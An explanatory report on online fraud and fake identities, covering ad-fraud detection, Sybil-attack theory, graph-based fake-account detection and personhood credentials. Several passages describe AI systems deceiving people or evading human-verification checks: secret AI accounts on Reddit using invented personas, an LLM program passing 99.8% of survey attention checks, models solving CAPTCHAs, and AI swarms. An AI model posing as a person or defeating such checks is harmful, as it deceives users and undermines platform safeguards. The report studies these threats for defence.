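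Dave, Guha and Zhang tested this on three weeks of records from a major ad network. With *τ* set to flag at most 0.5% of legitimate cases, ViceROI caught 23.6% of the fraud, and 88.3% of its flags were correct. The fraud it caught included six very different kinds of scheme, and only one of the network's nearly 100 existing filters performed better overall. The figures imply that about 14% of the cases were fraudulent. If only 2% had been fraudulent, about half of the flags would have been wrong at the same error rates.

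Fraudsters can evade the test by earning less per user. In simulations, a botnet had to grow about a hundredfold, with no increase in revenue, to reach the edge of the permitted range. This was a serious obstacle in 2011, when an infected computer cost about 18 cents, because a fraudster had to spend $18 on computers to earn what one had earned before. It may be a smaller obstacle now, because people buy infected TV boxes with their own money, and an operator who also rents out the boxes' internet connections can afford to earn very little from each box's ads.

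### Declaring who may sell

Methbot could sell fake ad space on The New York Times partly because buyers could not easily look up who was allowed to sell the real space. In 2017 the IAB Tech Lab, an industry standards body, introduced ads.txt, a public file in which a website lists the companies and accounts that may sell its ad space. When a bid request names the site, the buyer can check whether the seller's account is on the list.

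*A Longitudinal Analysis of the ads.txt Standard* (Bashir, Arshad and colleagues, 2019) tracked the standard for 15 months. Among the 100,000 most popular websites, more than 60% of those that sold ads through real-time auctions had adopted it. Buyers generally seemed to respect the lists of authorised sellers, but major exchanges still bought some unauthorised space, and many files contained errors.

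Even a perfect file would not show whether a visitor is real, and a fraudster can publish a valid one for a site full of bots. *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation*, by Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq, describes another gap, in which unrelated websites share one seller account and advertisers can't tell a disreputable site's ad space from the rest.

### Cutting off the money

The best evidence for targeting payments comes from email spam. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues bought medicines, fake watches and software from sellers that advertised through spam, and traced the banks that processed the card payments. Three banks processed the payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. A spammer can replace a blocked web address in minutes for a few dollars, but finding another bank takes much longer.

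*Priceless* (McCoy and colleagues, 2012) examined what happened when brand owners exploited this weakness. An investigator made a test purchase, identified the seller's bank and complained to the card network, which pressed the bank to close the seller's account. Sustained complaints left some sellers unable to take card payments for those brands.

The method is harder to apply to ad fraud. Someone who buys a fake watch learns which bank took the money, but an advertiser who pays for a fake click sees only the company it paid directly. Zhukov moved his proceeds through accounts in six countries. Bank accounts are still useful evidence for an ad network, which can treat apparently separate publishers as one if their payments go to the same account.

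### Paying for sales

An advertiser could instead pay according to what visitors do after clicking. Many search networks adopted a partial version called smart pricing, which lowers the price of clicks from publishers whose visitors seldom buy or sign up. Suppose a publisher sends 100 real visitors, ten of whom buy something, and then adds 100 bot clicks. The share of its clicks that lead to a sale falls from 10% to 5%, so the network halves the price of each click, and the advertiser pays the same per sale as before.

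ZeroAccess got past the bot detectors by hijacking real people's searches, but those people bought less when they landed on the wrong site. Some of the 54 sellers made sales at only a third of the usual rate, and smart pricing cut what they earned.

Fraudsters also faked the sign-ups. To measure this, Dave and colleagues ran nonsense ads that led to a form asking for things like a "mobile pen number". They received 734 submissions in 26 days, 422 of them through two publishers linked to ZeroAccess. ZeroAccess's software waited a random 60 to 160 seconds, then submitted the form blank. Even a few faked sign-ups could pay well, because they raised the price of the publisher's clicks for every advertiser.

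Counting only purchases makes fraud harder because purchases cost money to fake, but a fraudster can still claim credit for a purchase that somebody else was going to make anyway. Shawn Hogan, once one of eBay's best-paid marketing partners, pleaded guilty to wire fraud for secretly planting files in people's browsers that earned him a commission when they later shopped on eBay.

### Who gains from policing

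Pearce and colleagues argue that many publishers are complicit because everybody along the chain takes a cut of each fake click. Advertisers can respond by bidding less, which complicates the incentive. Wilbur and Zhu (2009), in *Click Fraud*, analyse a search auction in which the winner pays the next-highest bid. Let *G* be the number of genuine clicks, *v* what the competing advertisers would pay for each, and *x* the fraudulent share of all clicks. If everyone knows *x*, the advertisers cut their bids by that share, and the search company takes in

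*v*(1 − *x*) × *G*/(1 − *x*) = *vG*,

the same as it would without fraud.

The next table applies this to ads on other publishers' sites, with 900 genuine clicks worth $1 each, 100 fake ones, and 70% of the money going to publishers.

| Situation | Ad network keeps | Honest publishers get | Fraudster gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fraud | $270 | $630 | $0 |
| Fraud that advertisers do not suspect | $300 | $630 | $70 |
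| Fraud that advertisers expect | $270 | $567 | $63 |

The network gains $30 while advertisers are unaware of the fraud. Once they adjust their bids, the network loses that gain and honest publishers earn less, much as honest musicians do when bots draw on a shared royalty pool. The network has no reason to pay for better detection either before or after the adjustment.

Wilbur and Zhu find that the result changes if advertisers are unsure how much fraud there is. When many advertisers compete for a search term, the advertisers cut their budgets to limit possible losses, and the search company loses revenue. When few compete, fraud can transfer money from the winning advertiser to the search company, which then gains by doing less to stop it.

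*Competition and Fraud in Online Advertising Markets* (Mungamuru and Weis, 2008) reaches a more optimistic conclusion because its model has rival ad networks. If one network filters out all the fake clicks in the example and another filters none, advertisers who can tell the difference will pay $1 per click at the first and 90 cents at the second, so honest publishers get 70 cents per click at the first and 63 at the second. If half of the second network's honest publishers then leave, the fraudulent share of its clicks rises from 10% to 18% and the value of a click there falls to 82 cents, which gives more publishers a reason to leave.

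The disagreement is therefore mostly about market conditions. Policing is profitable for a network if advertisers can compare the quality of different networks' traffic and easily switch, but they have often been unable to. *Measuring and Fingerprinting Click-Spam in Ad Networks* (Dave, Guha and Zhang, 2012) introduced a way for advertisers to measure fake clicks themselves, because none existed. The paper also reported that major networks were missing attacks that made up an estimated 10–25% of the clicks studied.

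### Ads shown to bots that said they were bots

A dispute that began in March 2025 shows how hard the comparison still is. *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*, from the advertising research company Adalytics, used records from three bots that visit websites for harmless purposes such as research and security. One of them, which belongs to the HTTP Archive, openly identifies itself and appears on the industry's standard list of bots. The study found that ads from thousands of organisations, including the US Navy, had nevertheless appeared to bots in data centres over at least five years. Some of the ads carried code that referred to bot-avoidance services. A tool from the verification company Integral Ad Science labelled bots as valid human traffic 17% of the time when they identified themselves and 77% of the time when they did not.

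DoubleVerify (2025), another verification company, replied that advertisers do not necessarily pay for ads viewed by bots, because it removes such views from the bill afterwards. It also said that more than 90% of the examples came from URLScan, a bot that does not declare itself, and that over half of the 115 examples contained no sign that DoubleVerify had measured the ad. By its own figures, declared bots and known data centres account for less than 1% of automated ad sales. Integral Ad Science also disputed the findings.

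Much of what Adalytics and DoubleVerify say is compatible. A rate of 0.3% among a billion ads a day would be three million ads, so Adalytics could find many examples even if the filters worked as DoubleVerify says. Adalytics did not estimate how common the problem was. The two companies conflict over who paid for the ads shown to bots. Adalytics wrote that some clients' records and invoices suggested they had been billed for ads shown to declared bots, but it later told a court that it had never said in the report that DoubleVerify's customers had paid for specific ads, according to MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Battles Adalytics Over 'Bot' Report*. In April 2026 a federal judge allowed DoubleVerify's defamation and false advertising claims to proceed, as MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Can Proceed With Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules* reports. The ruling does not decide whether the Adalytics report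 was accurate.

Some bots that were very easy to detect got through the first filter. Sources interviewed for AdExchanger's *Verification Providers Missed Easy-To-Spot Bots, Says Adalytics. What Went Wrong?* suggested that platforms that sell ad space may not pass on a bot's description of itself, or that verification companies may check only a sample of views. One bot-detection specialist thought that neither sampling nor deliberate testing could explain three years of errors. The publisher Arena Group took a simpler approach and stopped showing ads to about 40% of its traffic. It told Adalytics that this costs nothing in the long run because advertisers trust it more, behaviour that Mungamuru and Weis predict.

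### Sites made only to carry ads

Even if every bot were removed, advertisers would still pay for nearly worthless views on made-for-advertising sites, whose visitors are real people. These sites buy visitors cheaply, often through ads on social media, and show them pages crowded with more ads. If a visitor costs 2 cents and sees 30 ads at $1.50 per thousand views, the site takes in 4.5 cents and makes a profit of 2.5 cents.

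In 2023 the Association of National Advertisers, an American trade group, estimated that such sites received 15% of its members' automated ad spending and 21% of the views. By late 2024 it put the share of spending at about 6%, after many buyers had started to exclude the sites. This large fall required no new detection technology, but the advertisers in these studies are probably more careful than most.

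ViceROI flagged some earlier sites of this type because they earned so much from each visitor. One showed no ads to people who came directly, including the ad network's reviewers, but showed pages full of ads to people who arrived through an ad.

Generated text saves this business little money. If a site pays $50 for an article and buys 100,000 visitors to it, the writing costs 0.05 cents per visitor, while the traffic costs 2 cents. Cheap text matters much more to sites that get their visitors free from search engines.

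### Why the loss totals disagree

Adalytics quotes a World Federation of Advertisers forecast that fraud would exceed $50 billion a year by 2025, and a forecast by the market research firm Juniper Research that it would reach $100 billion a year by 2023. But the Association of National Advertisers and White Ops (now HUMAN Security) estimated losses to bots at only $5.8 billion in 2019. Some totals include every kind of deception, while others cover only bots. Forecasts that extend a trend can also grow without new evidence. Many of the estimates come from companies that sell fraud detection, or rely on their data, and trade groups use the estimates to demand better treatment from ad sellers.

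Estimates of a single scheme can differ just as widely. MediaPost's *'Methbot' Digital Ad Fraudster Gets 10-Year Prison Term* reports that Methbot could sell $3–5 million of ads a day, while prosecutors put its total takings at just over $7 million. The first figure is the operation's peak capacity and the second covers the payments attributed to it in court, so the true loss may lie between them. BADBOX 3.0's peak of 40 billion bid requests a day is an even weaker measure of losses, because a request earns nothing unless somebody buys the ad.

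Pearce and colleagues based their estimate of $100,000 a day on 54 sellers that produced at least 100,000 clicks a day. They doubled that count to allow for sellers they could not confirm, multiplied it by five to include other ad networks, and assumed 10 cents a click. They consider the original click count solid and the $100,000 a "best guess".

### Which lessons are established

Court records and captured malware show that software can fake anything a viewer's device reports about itself. Bots that fail checks based on these reports are still worth removing, but passing is weak evidence that a viewer is real. Operators also rebuild after a takedown if the business remains profitable. BADBOX 3.0 appeared after the 2025 action against its predecessor, and HUMAN Security expects its operators to adapt again.

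The evidence for economic defences is promising but less complete. ViceROI's published results come from one network in 2013, although UC San Diego announced that a major network had adopted the approach and that this had an immediate effect on its traffic. The evidence that payment intervention works comes from cases involving people selling goods, not ad fraud. Researchers have measured how many sites use ads.txt, but not how much fraud it prevents. The claim that honest policing is profitable rests mainly on models. Zhukov's long prison sentence may have deterred some people, but larger schemes followed it, and the number of schemes it prevented can't be counted.

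## What can be proved about stopping one person from posing as many?

To pose as many people, Michael Smith needed thousands of invented subscribers and Methbot needed hundreds of thousands of home internet addresses. Computer scientists and economists have proved several results about when one participant can pass for many. Most are discouraging, but they show what a defence has to rely on.

### Why a test can't replace an authority

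Douceur's 2002 paper on the Sybil attack considers a computer that receives messages from strangers and has nobody to ask who they are. It can establish that two strangers are different only by setting a task that one of them could not do alone. Douceur shows why this fails when resources are unequal:

1. The weakest honest participant must be able to pass the test. Suppose that is a cheap phone, which needs all its computing power for one minute.
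2. An attacker with 1,000 times as much computing power can complete 1,000 such tests in the same minute.
3. The attacker can therefore present 1,000 identities, each of which has done everything that an honest participant has to do.

A harder test would not help, because it would exclude the phone.

Even the limit of 1,000 holds only if everybody takes the test at once. If people can take it whenever they arrive, somebody with one phone can pass 1,440 times a day under different names. Tests of storage partly avoid this problem, because the computer can repeatedly request samples of a large file that each identity must keep. But honest participants would then have to give up most of their storage space.

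Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers can make the problem worse. If a newcomer needs 50 vouchers, the attacker with 1,000 identities can use them to admit an unlimited number of fakes. Somebody with one phone can also exploit vouching if honest members run their tests at different times. Among 10,000 honest members, that person can pass the tests of each group of 50 under a different name, gaining 200 accepted identities.

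Douceur concludes that a large open system needs an authority that ties each identity to one participant. More than two decades later, *A Survey of Recent Advancements in Secure Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2025) still attributes these networks' vulnerability to the lack of such an authority and of any control over who joins. A system may also depend on an authority implicitly. For example, a system that allows only one account per internet address relies on the organisations that allocate addresses.

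A social media company issues its own accounts but usually doesn't know how many people hold them. It is therefore in much the same position as Douceur's computer, unless it can use information from a phone company or passport office.

### Why newcomers have to pay

A person needs only one identity at a time for whitewashing, which means dropping an identity with a bad record and starting again under a new one. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) calculate how much honest people lose because of this. In their model, strangers meet in random pairs, and each chooses whether to deal honestly or cheat. Two honest players get 1 each, and two cheats get nothing. If only one player cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the victim loses 1. Everyone can see the record attached to each name. After each round, a share *α* of the players leaves and newcomers replace them.

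Players with permanent names can stay honest by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. But if names are free, a player can cheat, gain an extra payoff of 1 and return under a new name. Newcomers must therefore do worse than established players by enough to cancel that gain. The most efficient way is to let established players cheat newcomers some of the time, which Friedman and Resnick call paying dues.

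Let *p* be the chance that an established player cheats a newcomer. Each such meeting gives the established player 1 more than an honest deal and the newcomer 2 less. On average, a round is then worth (2 − *α*)*p* less to a newcomer than to an established player. A cheat has a 1 − *α* chance of still being there for the next round, so the dues deter cheating if

(1 − *α*)(2 − *α*)*p* ≥ 1.

If a tenth of the players leave each round (*α* = 0.1), established players must cheat newcomers in at least 58% of their meetings. The group then loses *α*/(2 − *α*) of what it could have earned, or about 5%. If a fifth leave each round, it loses 11%.

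Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement can do much better than always distrusting newcomers. Players could distrust newcomers only after somebody has cheated, but in a large group somebody slips up in nearly every round, so the distrust would be almost permanent. The loss therefore comes from letting people take new names for free, and a cleverer reputation system can't remove it.

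On real sites, newcomers may have to accept lower prices or slower service until they build a reputation. Tang (2008), in *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems*, cites a field experiment in which a high-reputation seller earned 8.1% more under an established identity than under new ones.

An entry fee could replace the dues, but it affects rich and poor people differently. Suppose money matters a hundred times less to a rich player than to a poor one. The fee must then be at least 100 to cancel the rich player's gain of 1 from cheating, but a poor player who stays for ten rounds can earn only 10 and won't join. Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person one permanent pseudonym in each community. Personhood credentials build on this idea.

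Their model also assumes that cheating always brings the same gain. But a seller could deliver cheap phone cases for a year, then take payment for a hundred laptops and disappear. Similarly, Haifeng Yu and colleagues point out in *SybilGuard* (2008) that fake identities can behave well at first and later do more damage than their earlier contributions were worth.

### Measuring trust from a chosen starting point

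Many reputation scores depend on ratings that participants give one another, so a cheat can create fake accounts to get good ratings. For example, on a site with five users, Ana trusts Ben and Cleo, Ben trusts Max, and both Cleo and Max trust Dev. If the site scores users by how many others trust them, Dev leads with two and Max has one.

Max then creates fake versions of the other four users and copies the whole pattern of trust. Fake Ana trusts fake Ben and fake Cleo, fake Ben trusts Max, and both fake Cleo and Max trust fake Dev. The nine accounts form two mirror images joined at Max. A rule that treats all participants alike must therefore give Dev and fake Dev the same score, so Max now controls an account that ties for first place.

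Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman used this argument in 2005 to prove that every rule of this kind is vulnerable, except a useless one that gives everybody the same score. Loiseau (2016) notes in *Network Economics* that the result holds even if the attacker can add only one account. Tang gives an example using PageRank, the formula behind Google's original search ranking. In a network of three pages, the owner of one page raises its score from 0.21 to 0.41 by adding a fake page and removing a link to a rival.

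The proof fails if the site measures trust from a chosen user, because that user and the fake copy are no longer interchangeable. Here are the scores after Max's attack, with Ana as the starting point:

| Account | Ratings received | Trust flowing from Ana | Steps from Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cleo | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dev | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Max | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Fake Dev | 2 | 1 | 3 |

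In the third column, each rating can carry at most one unit of trust, and an account's score is the largest amount that can reach it from Ana. Dev can receive one unit through Cleo and another through Ben and Max. Trust can reach a fake account only through Max, who receives just one unit, so no fake account can score higher than Max.

Max can still lower Dev's score to 1, which makes them tie, by withdrawing his own rating of Dev. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) say in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that the flow rule protects rankings, but they assume that participants report honestly.

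More seriously, they point out that the fakes' combined score can grow without limit. If Max rates 100 fakes, each gets a score of 1, so a site that rewards accounts in proportion to their scores would give Max and his fakes 101 times what he should get. The site can prevent this by calculating all the flows together, so that Max and his fakes share the one unit that arrives through Ben.

Ranking by the number of steps from Ana would stop Max from overtaking Dev by withdrawing a rating, but it ignores how many supporters each has. Dev and Max tie at two steps even though Dev has two supporters and Max has only one genuine supporter.

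A trusted authority also has to choose Ana as the starting point, because the rule will favour Max if she is a friend of his. The rule puts newcomers at a further disadvantage, since an honest newcomer will score nothing if nobody Ana trusts knows them.

### Searching the friendship network

On a social network, one person can easily create a million fake accounts and link them to each other. Persuading real people to link to them should be much harder. Graph-based defences use this difference by taking short random walks from trusted accounts, moving at each step to a randomly chosen friend.

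Suppose a network has a million real accounts with ten friends each, and 10,000 links between real and fake accounts. At each step, a random walk among the real accounts has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of crossing one of these attack links. A ten-step walk reaches the fakes about 1% of the time, whether there are a thousand of them or a billion.

SybilLimit, a protocol published in 2008, provides a guarantee based on this idea. It checks whether random walks from a trusted account meet random walks from the account being tested. In a network of *n* real accounts, it accepts at most on the order of log *n* fakes per attack link. In simulations with a million real accounts, it accepted about ten per link, compared with about 2,000 for its predecessor, SybilGuard. The guarantee fails above roughly 100,000 attack links, and it depends on short walks being able to reach most of the real network.

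A related system, SybilRank, spreads trust outwards from known real accounts for a limited number of steps. It then ranks every account by the trust it receives, adjusted for its number of friends. *Aiding the detection of fake accounts in large scale social online services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012) tested SybilRank on Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, with about 11 million users. About 90% of the 200,000 accounts that SybilRank rated most likely to be fake deserved suspension. Only about 5% of the user-reported accounts that Tuenti's staff inspected were fake.

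SybilRank also needed little computing power. Blogthinkbig's *Social networking holds the key to preventing dangerous Sybil attacks* reports that 11 ordinary rented machines could process a network of 160 million accounts within 33 hours. But about 20,000 of the 200,000 suspects did not deserve suspension, so Tuenti still needed people to check the suspects. The 90% figure also doesn't measure how many fakes were missed because they ranked higher.

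*Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2011), by Zhi Yang and colleagues, examined more than 600,000 fake accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network, and found that they behaved very differently from what these methods assume. Few had links to other fakes, and most of those links were accidental. Each fake had befriended real people directly. SybilLimit's bound offers no protection here, because a limit of ten fakes per attack link is useless if every fake has dozens of them.

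Íntegro, a later system, tries to predict which real users are likely to befriend fakes and trusts their links less. Boshmaf (2016) reports that it was up to ten times as precise as SybilRank when deployed at Tuenti. If so, at most about 10% of SybilRank's suspects in some part of that comparison were fake, far below the 90% in the earlier test. The two results may come from different parts of the rankings, but the gap is still a reason not to rely on the 90%.

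Graph-based methods can also reject real people. They work by finding a tightly knit community around the trusted accounts, and some real communities have few links to the rest of a network. If 500 speakers of a minority language have only 20 friendships with outsiders, their part of the network looks like 500 fakes behind 20 attack links. A method that accepts ten accounts per link would admit about 200 of them. Choosing trusted accounts in many communities helps only if the company knows those communities exist. An attacker can also focus on befriending people in a trusted account's community, where each link is more valuable.

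### Judging accounts by their behaviour

A company can also look at how people respond to an account. Fake accounts send friend requests to different people than real users do, and those people respond differently. The Facebook system in *Friend or Faux* (2020) uses both differences to detect fakes. Even for new users who had sent only a few requests, it had more than a 90% chance of rating a random fake as more suspicious than a random real user. This approach is promising because a fraudster can copy a profile more easily than control whether strangers accept a request. But where fakes are rare, a score this accurate is better for choosing accounts to check than for banning them automatically.

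Academic researchers seldom have access to friend requests, so they usually train detectors on public details such as an account's age, follower count and posting times. These detectors often score nearly perfectly on standard collections of labelled accounts. Chris Hays and colleagues found in 2023 that very simple rules using a few of these details did almost as well on most collections, and that detectors trained on some collections did poorly on others. The high scores therefore depend largely on how researchers gathered and labelled the accounts. For example, if all the bots in a collection come from one spam campaign, a detector may learn that campaign's habits and miss bots from other campaigns.

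Language models make public behaviour even less informative. Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer described a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that posted generated text. They found it because some accounts had accidentally published messages in which the model identified itself as an AI. Classifiers for generated text could not separate the accounts from human ones, but the accounts' coordinated behaviour still revealed them. A more careful operator would have filtered out the self-identifying messages, so this network is no guide to how many better-run ones exist.

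People can miss these accounts too. *Social Turing Tests* found that experts were very good at spotting fake accounts on Facebook and Renren, but it was written before modern language models. In April 2025 the moderators of Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite challenges to their opinions, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had secretly run AI accounts there for months. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some under invented identities such as a trauma counsellor. According to the researchers, no user raised the possibility that AI had written the comments. The researchers said they had checked each comment before it appeared, so the experiment tested only supervised accounts. Nobody had asked the forum's users to look for bots.

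*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues, Science, 2026) warns about groups of AI-run accounts that keep consistent identities, remember past conversations and adjust their tactics together. It bases this warning on what current systems can do and does not measure an actual swarm. It recommends looking for statistically unlikely coordination between accounts. This seems likely to keep working longer than judging each account's writing, because accounts with a common purpose have to promote the same thing at some point. But members of fan clubs and protest movements also promote the same thing, so a detector that flags coordination alone would flag them too.

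### What a fake account costs

None of these defences makes fakes impossible, so one practical way to compare them is by how much they raise the price of a fake account. Over ten months in 2012 and 2013, Kurt Thomas and colleagues bought about 120,000 Twitter accounts from 27 merchants for around $5,000, or about 4 cents each. They used what they learned to identify several million more accounts from the same merchants, and Twitter disabled 95% of them.

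The listed price can understate what a buyer pays for a working account. Just after Twitter's action, about 90% of newly bought accounts arrived suspended, so at 4 cents each a working one would have cost 40 cents. Two weeks later only about half arrived suspended, which lowered the cost to about 8 cents. The merchants had adapted quickly, so Twitter would have needed to repeat its action continually to keep that cost up.

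Many platforms now require a phone number. Since December 2025 the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index has tracked what vendors charge to receive the text message that confirms a new account. In the year to July 2025, the average price was:

| Country of the phone number | Average price per verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
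| Russia | $0.08 |

According to the index, prices are high in Japan and Australia partly because of the cost of SIM cards and rules that require buyers to show photo identification. By checking identification, phone companies act as the kind of authority that Douceur considered necessary. If Chatbot Arena required phone verification, verifying the 2,060 accounts that might lift a model from fifth place to first would cost about $10,000 with Japanese numbers, but only about $200 with British ones. Strict rules in one country therefore give little protection to a site that accepts numbers from everywhere.

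Price is an imperfect measure of security because it also depends on demand. In the index, prices for accounts on some messaging apps rose before national elections, though fake accounts had not necessarily become harder to create. A fake account's price is also only useful relative to what the account can earn. Four cents may be too much to pay for a single vote on a forum, while $4.93 is trivial if the account will receive $100.

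Cryptocurrency companies often create that situation by giving free tokens to everyone who has used their software. They usually count users by wallet, and one person can open as many wallets as they like. In May 2024 LayerZero, a company whose software connects different blockchains, offered an amnesty before distributing its token. People who reported their own fake wallets could keep 15% of the tokens those wallets would have received. After the deadline, anyone who exposed other people's fake wallets could claim 10% of those wallets' tokens, and the fake wallets would get nothing. LayerZero's initial list of suspects contained about 800,000 wallets.

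An operator who stays silent and has a chance *p* of being caught keeps, on average, 1 − *p* of the allocation, while one who confesses keeps 15%. Confessing therefore pays more only if *p* is above 85%. The bounty helped to raise *p* by giving thousands of strangers, and perhaps some former partners, a reason to investigate. It was also sensible to set the bounty below what a confession paid, because otherwise operators could have made more by getting a friend to report them.

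The offer still left operators a way to profit. Somebody with 100 fake wallets could confess to the 50 easiest to find and stay silent about the rest, provided the confession didn't link the two groups. Bounties also encourage weak accusations if making them takes little money or effort, and honest people whose wallets resemble fake ones then have to answer them. LayerZero had to decide which accusations to believe, so even this scheme relied on a central authority.

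## Can people prove they are real and unique without saying who they are?

LayerZero had to judge which wallets belonged to the same person. Most websites have the easier task of checking whether a user is a person at all. They usually use a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, such as picking out the pictures that contain a bus. CAPTCHAs never limited anyone to one account, since one person can solve many of them. They also no longer reliably keep software out.

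### Why tests of humanness weakened

*Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) compared people with AI models on 20 types of puzzle. People succeeded 93.3% of the time, and every model did far worse. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90% of the puzzles on uncluttered pages. The two papers used different sets of puzzles, so their results don't show exactly how much the models improved.

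Websites can make the test harder by also checking how a visitor clicks and drags. On the eight puzzle types that allowed such a check, Opus's success rate fell from 88% to 24%, and the best model reached 45%. But if a site allows five attempts, a bot that succeeds 45% of the time gets in about 95% of the time. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) also cites a solver that recovered from each new defence within months, and *Broken Gates* (2026), which found defences of this kind broadly ineffective against seven solving services and six AI agents.

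Fraudsters could pay people to solve the puzzles, so they didn't need better AI. By 2010 this cost as little as $1 per thousand puzzles, according to Porcelli. At that price, Michael Smith could have got all 10,000 of his bot accounts past one puzzle each for $10.

Online surveys that pay participants rely on attention checks, questions meant to catch bots and careless people. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that passed 99.8% of 6,000 checks. The program gave a language model an invented age, income and education, and reminded it of its earlier answers. The program then moved the mouse and typed like a person, with typos. One question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time.

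It also adjusted its answers to fit the invented person. When posing as people who had not finished high school, it identified 30% of American state capitals, compared with 95.5% when posing as people with postgraduate degrees. Its overall score of 75% was unrealistically high, so a researcher might notice a problem in the full results even if each respondent looked normal.

Westwood measured what such a program can do but did not measure how many survey respondents are programs. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that he overstates the threat and confuses separate risks. One of these researchers works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it.

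### How a personhood credential works

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose checking people once, offline, instead of testing them at every website. A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person who holds only one such proof, without revealing who. The cryptography can vary, but a typical design has three steps:

1. **Enrolment.** An issuer, such as a government office, checks that the applicant is a person and has not enrolled before. The applicant's phone creates a secret number, *s*, and the issuer signs it without seeing it, much as someone could sign a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper.
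2. **Proof.** When a website asks, the phone proves that it holds a secret signed by the issuer, without revealing the secret or the signature.
3. **Site code.** The phone calculates *f*(*s*, website's name) and proves that it did so correctly. The function *f* always gives the same code for the same website, but nobody can work backwards from the code to *s*.

The second step uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that a red ball and a green ball have different colours. Your friend hides the balls behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so 20 correct answers should convince your friend, who still doesn't know which ball is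 red.

For example, a user called Nadia enrols at her town hall. She joins a review site, which receives the code 7F3A and opens an account. She then joins a music service, which receives C912. If the two companies compare their lists, they find no matching codes. If she tries to open a second account at the review site, her phone can only produce 7F3A again, so the site refuses. If the site bans her for fake reviews, she can't return under a new name. This is close to the single permanent pseudonym in each community that Friedman and Resnick preferred.

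The town hall knows that Nadia enrolled, but cannot follow her online because it never saw *s*. If it had, it could calculate her code for any website. The companies could still connect her accounts if she used the same email address, bank card or internet connection, which the credential does not hide.

The limit of one account applies to each issuer separately, so if a website accepts three issuers, Nadia may be able to open three accounts. Replacing a lost credential can also weaken the limit, because a new secret produces new codes. A banned user could claim to have lost a phone and start again.

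Adler and colleagues base their case on the belief that AI could not pass for a person offline or forge advanced cryptography. In-person enrolment is therefore very important, and issuers would need a way to replace the cryptography if someone found a weakness in it.

### Who should check that people are unique?

| Way to enrol | What it assumes | Whom it may exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Iris scan | The scanner can't be fooled, and its operator is honest | People who live far from a scanner, have certain eye conditions or refuse to give biometric data |
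| Government document | The state issues one identity per person and doesn't invent people | People without papers or a suitable phone, and those the state wants to silence |
| Vouching by members | Members know one another and don't vouch for fakes | Newcomers and people with few connections |
| Live test or gathering | Nobody can take part twice at once | People who can't attend because of work, illness or distance |

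World ID is the largest iris-based system. A device called an Orb scans a person's irises, and World compares the scan with those of people already enrolled. World says it has verified about 18 million people, up from 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* reports that anyone in those countries can install the app, but they must still visit an Orb to prove they are human.

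Comparing irises also gets harder as more people enrol. Suppose two different people's irises match by mistake once in ten billion comparisons. With 18 million people enrolled, the system would wrongly reject about one newcomer in 550. With 5 billion, it would wrongly reject 39%. A stricter definition of a match would let more real newcomers in, but also more people who had enrolled before.

Several governments have restricted World's data collection, though some later lifted their restrictions. Spain's data protection agency ordered a temporary halt in March 2024. In January 2025, Brazil's regulator stopped World from paying people for scans because it was concerned that payment undermined their consent.

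Large companies have nevertheless begun to work with World ID. In July 2026 the World Foundation raised $52 million to expand it across Zoom, Tinder and Docusign, according to Dina's *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (2026). Singal's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (2026) reports that World introduced tools for banks in October. Public evidence that World ID has reduced fraud on any of these services is still lacking. Tinder, for example, could test this by comparing reports of fake profiles before and after it introduced the check. Comparing verified users with unverified ones would be less informative, because scammers are probably less willing to verify themselves.

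Credentials based on government documents could reach more people quickly, and British Columbia already issues a similar one. But about 850 million people worldwide have no official identification, according to Adler and colleagues.

The European Union requires every member state to offer a free digital identity wallet, an app for official documents, by December 24, 2026. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that only three of the 27 had delivered one. In December, Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) quoted a Latvian official as saying practically no country would meet the deadline.

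Even a finished wallet would not yet be a personhood credential. Porcelli points out that a user can have several pseudonyms at the same website, and can delete one and get another. Websites can also recognise identity data that a user shows to more than one of them, and any website that requests the data must register with the authorities.

Porcelli suggests putting a single registered issuer between the wallet and the websites. The issuer would check the wallet and sign a limited number of anonymous tokens without seeing them, and the user's browser would use one at each visit. This would protect privacy using existing standards, but a user could get extra tokens by returning under a new pseudonym. A firm limit on each person would therefore require changes to the wallet itself.

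Some systems need no state or scanner. BrightID and Proof of Humanity rely on members vouching for one another, which has the weaknesses described earlier for friendship networks. Proof of Humanity had only about 17,000 members in 2022. Idena instead made everybody take a short test at the same time, an approach Douceur thought might limit fakes. The test did show that each account had a person behind it, but many of those people were working for somebody else. Porcelli cites research that found hidden pools of accounts, most of them run by "puppeteers". Some puppeteers paid the real participants to hand over their keys. In May 2022, 23 operators held about two fifths of Idena's accounts, and possibly more.

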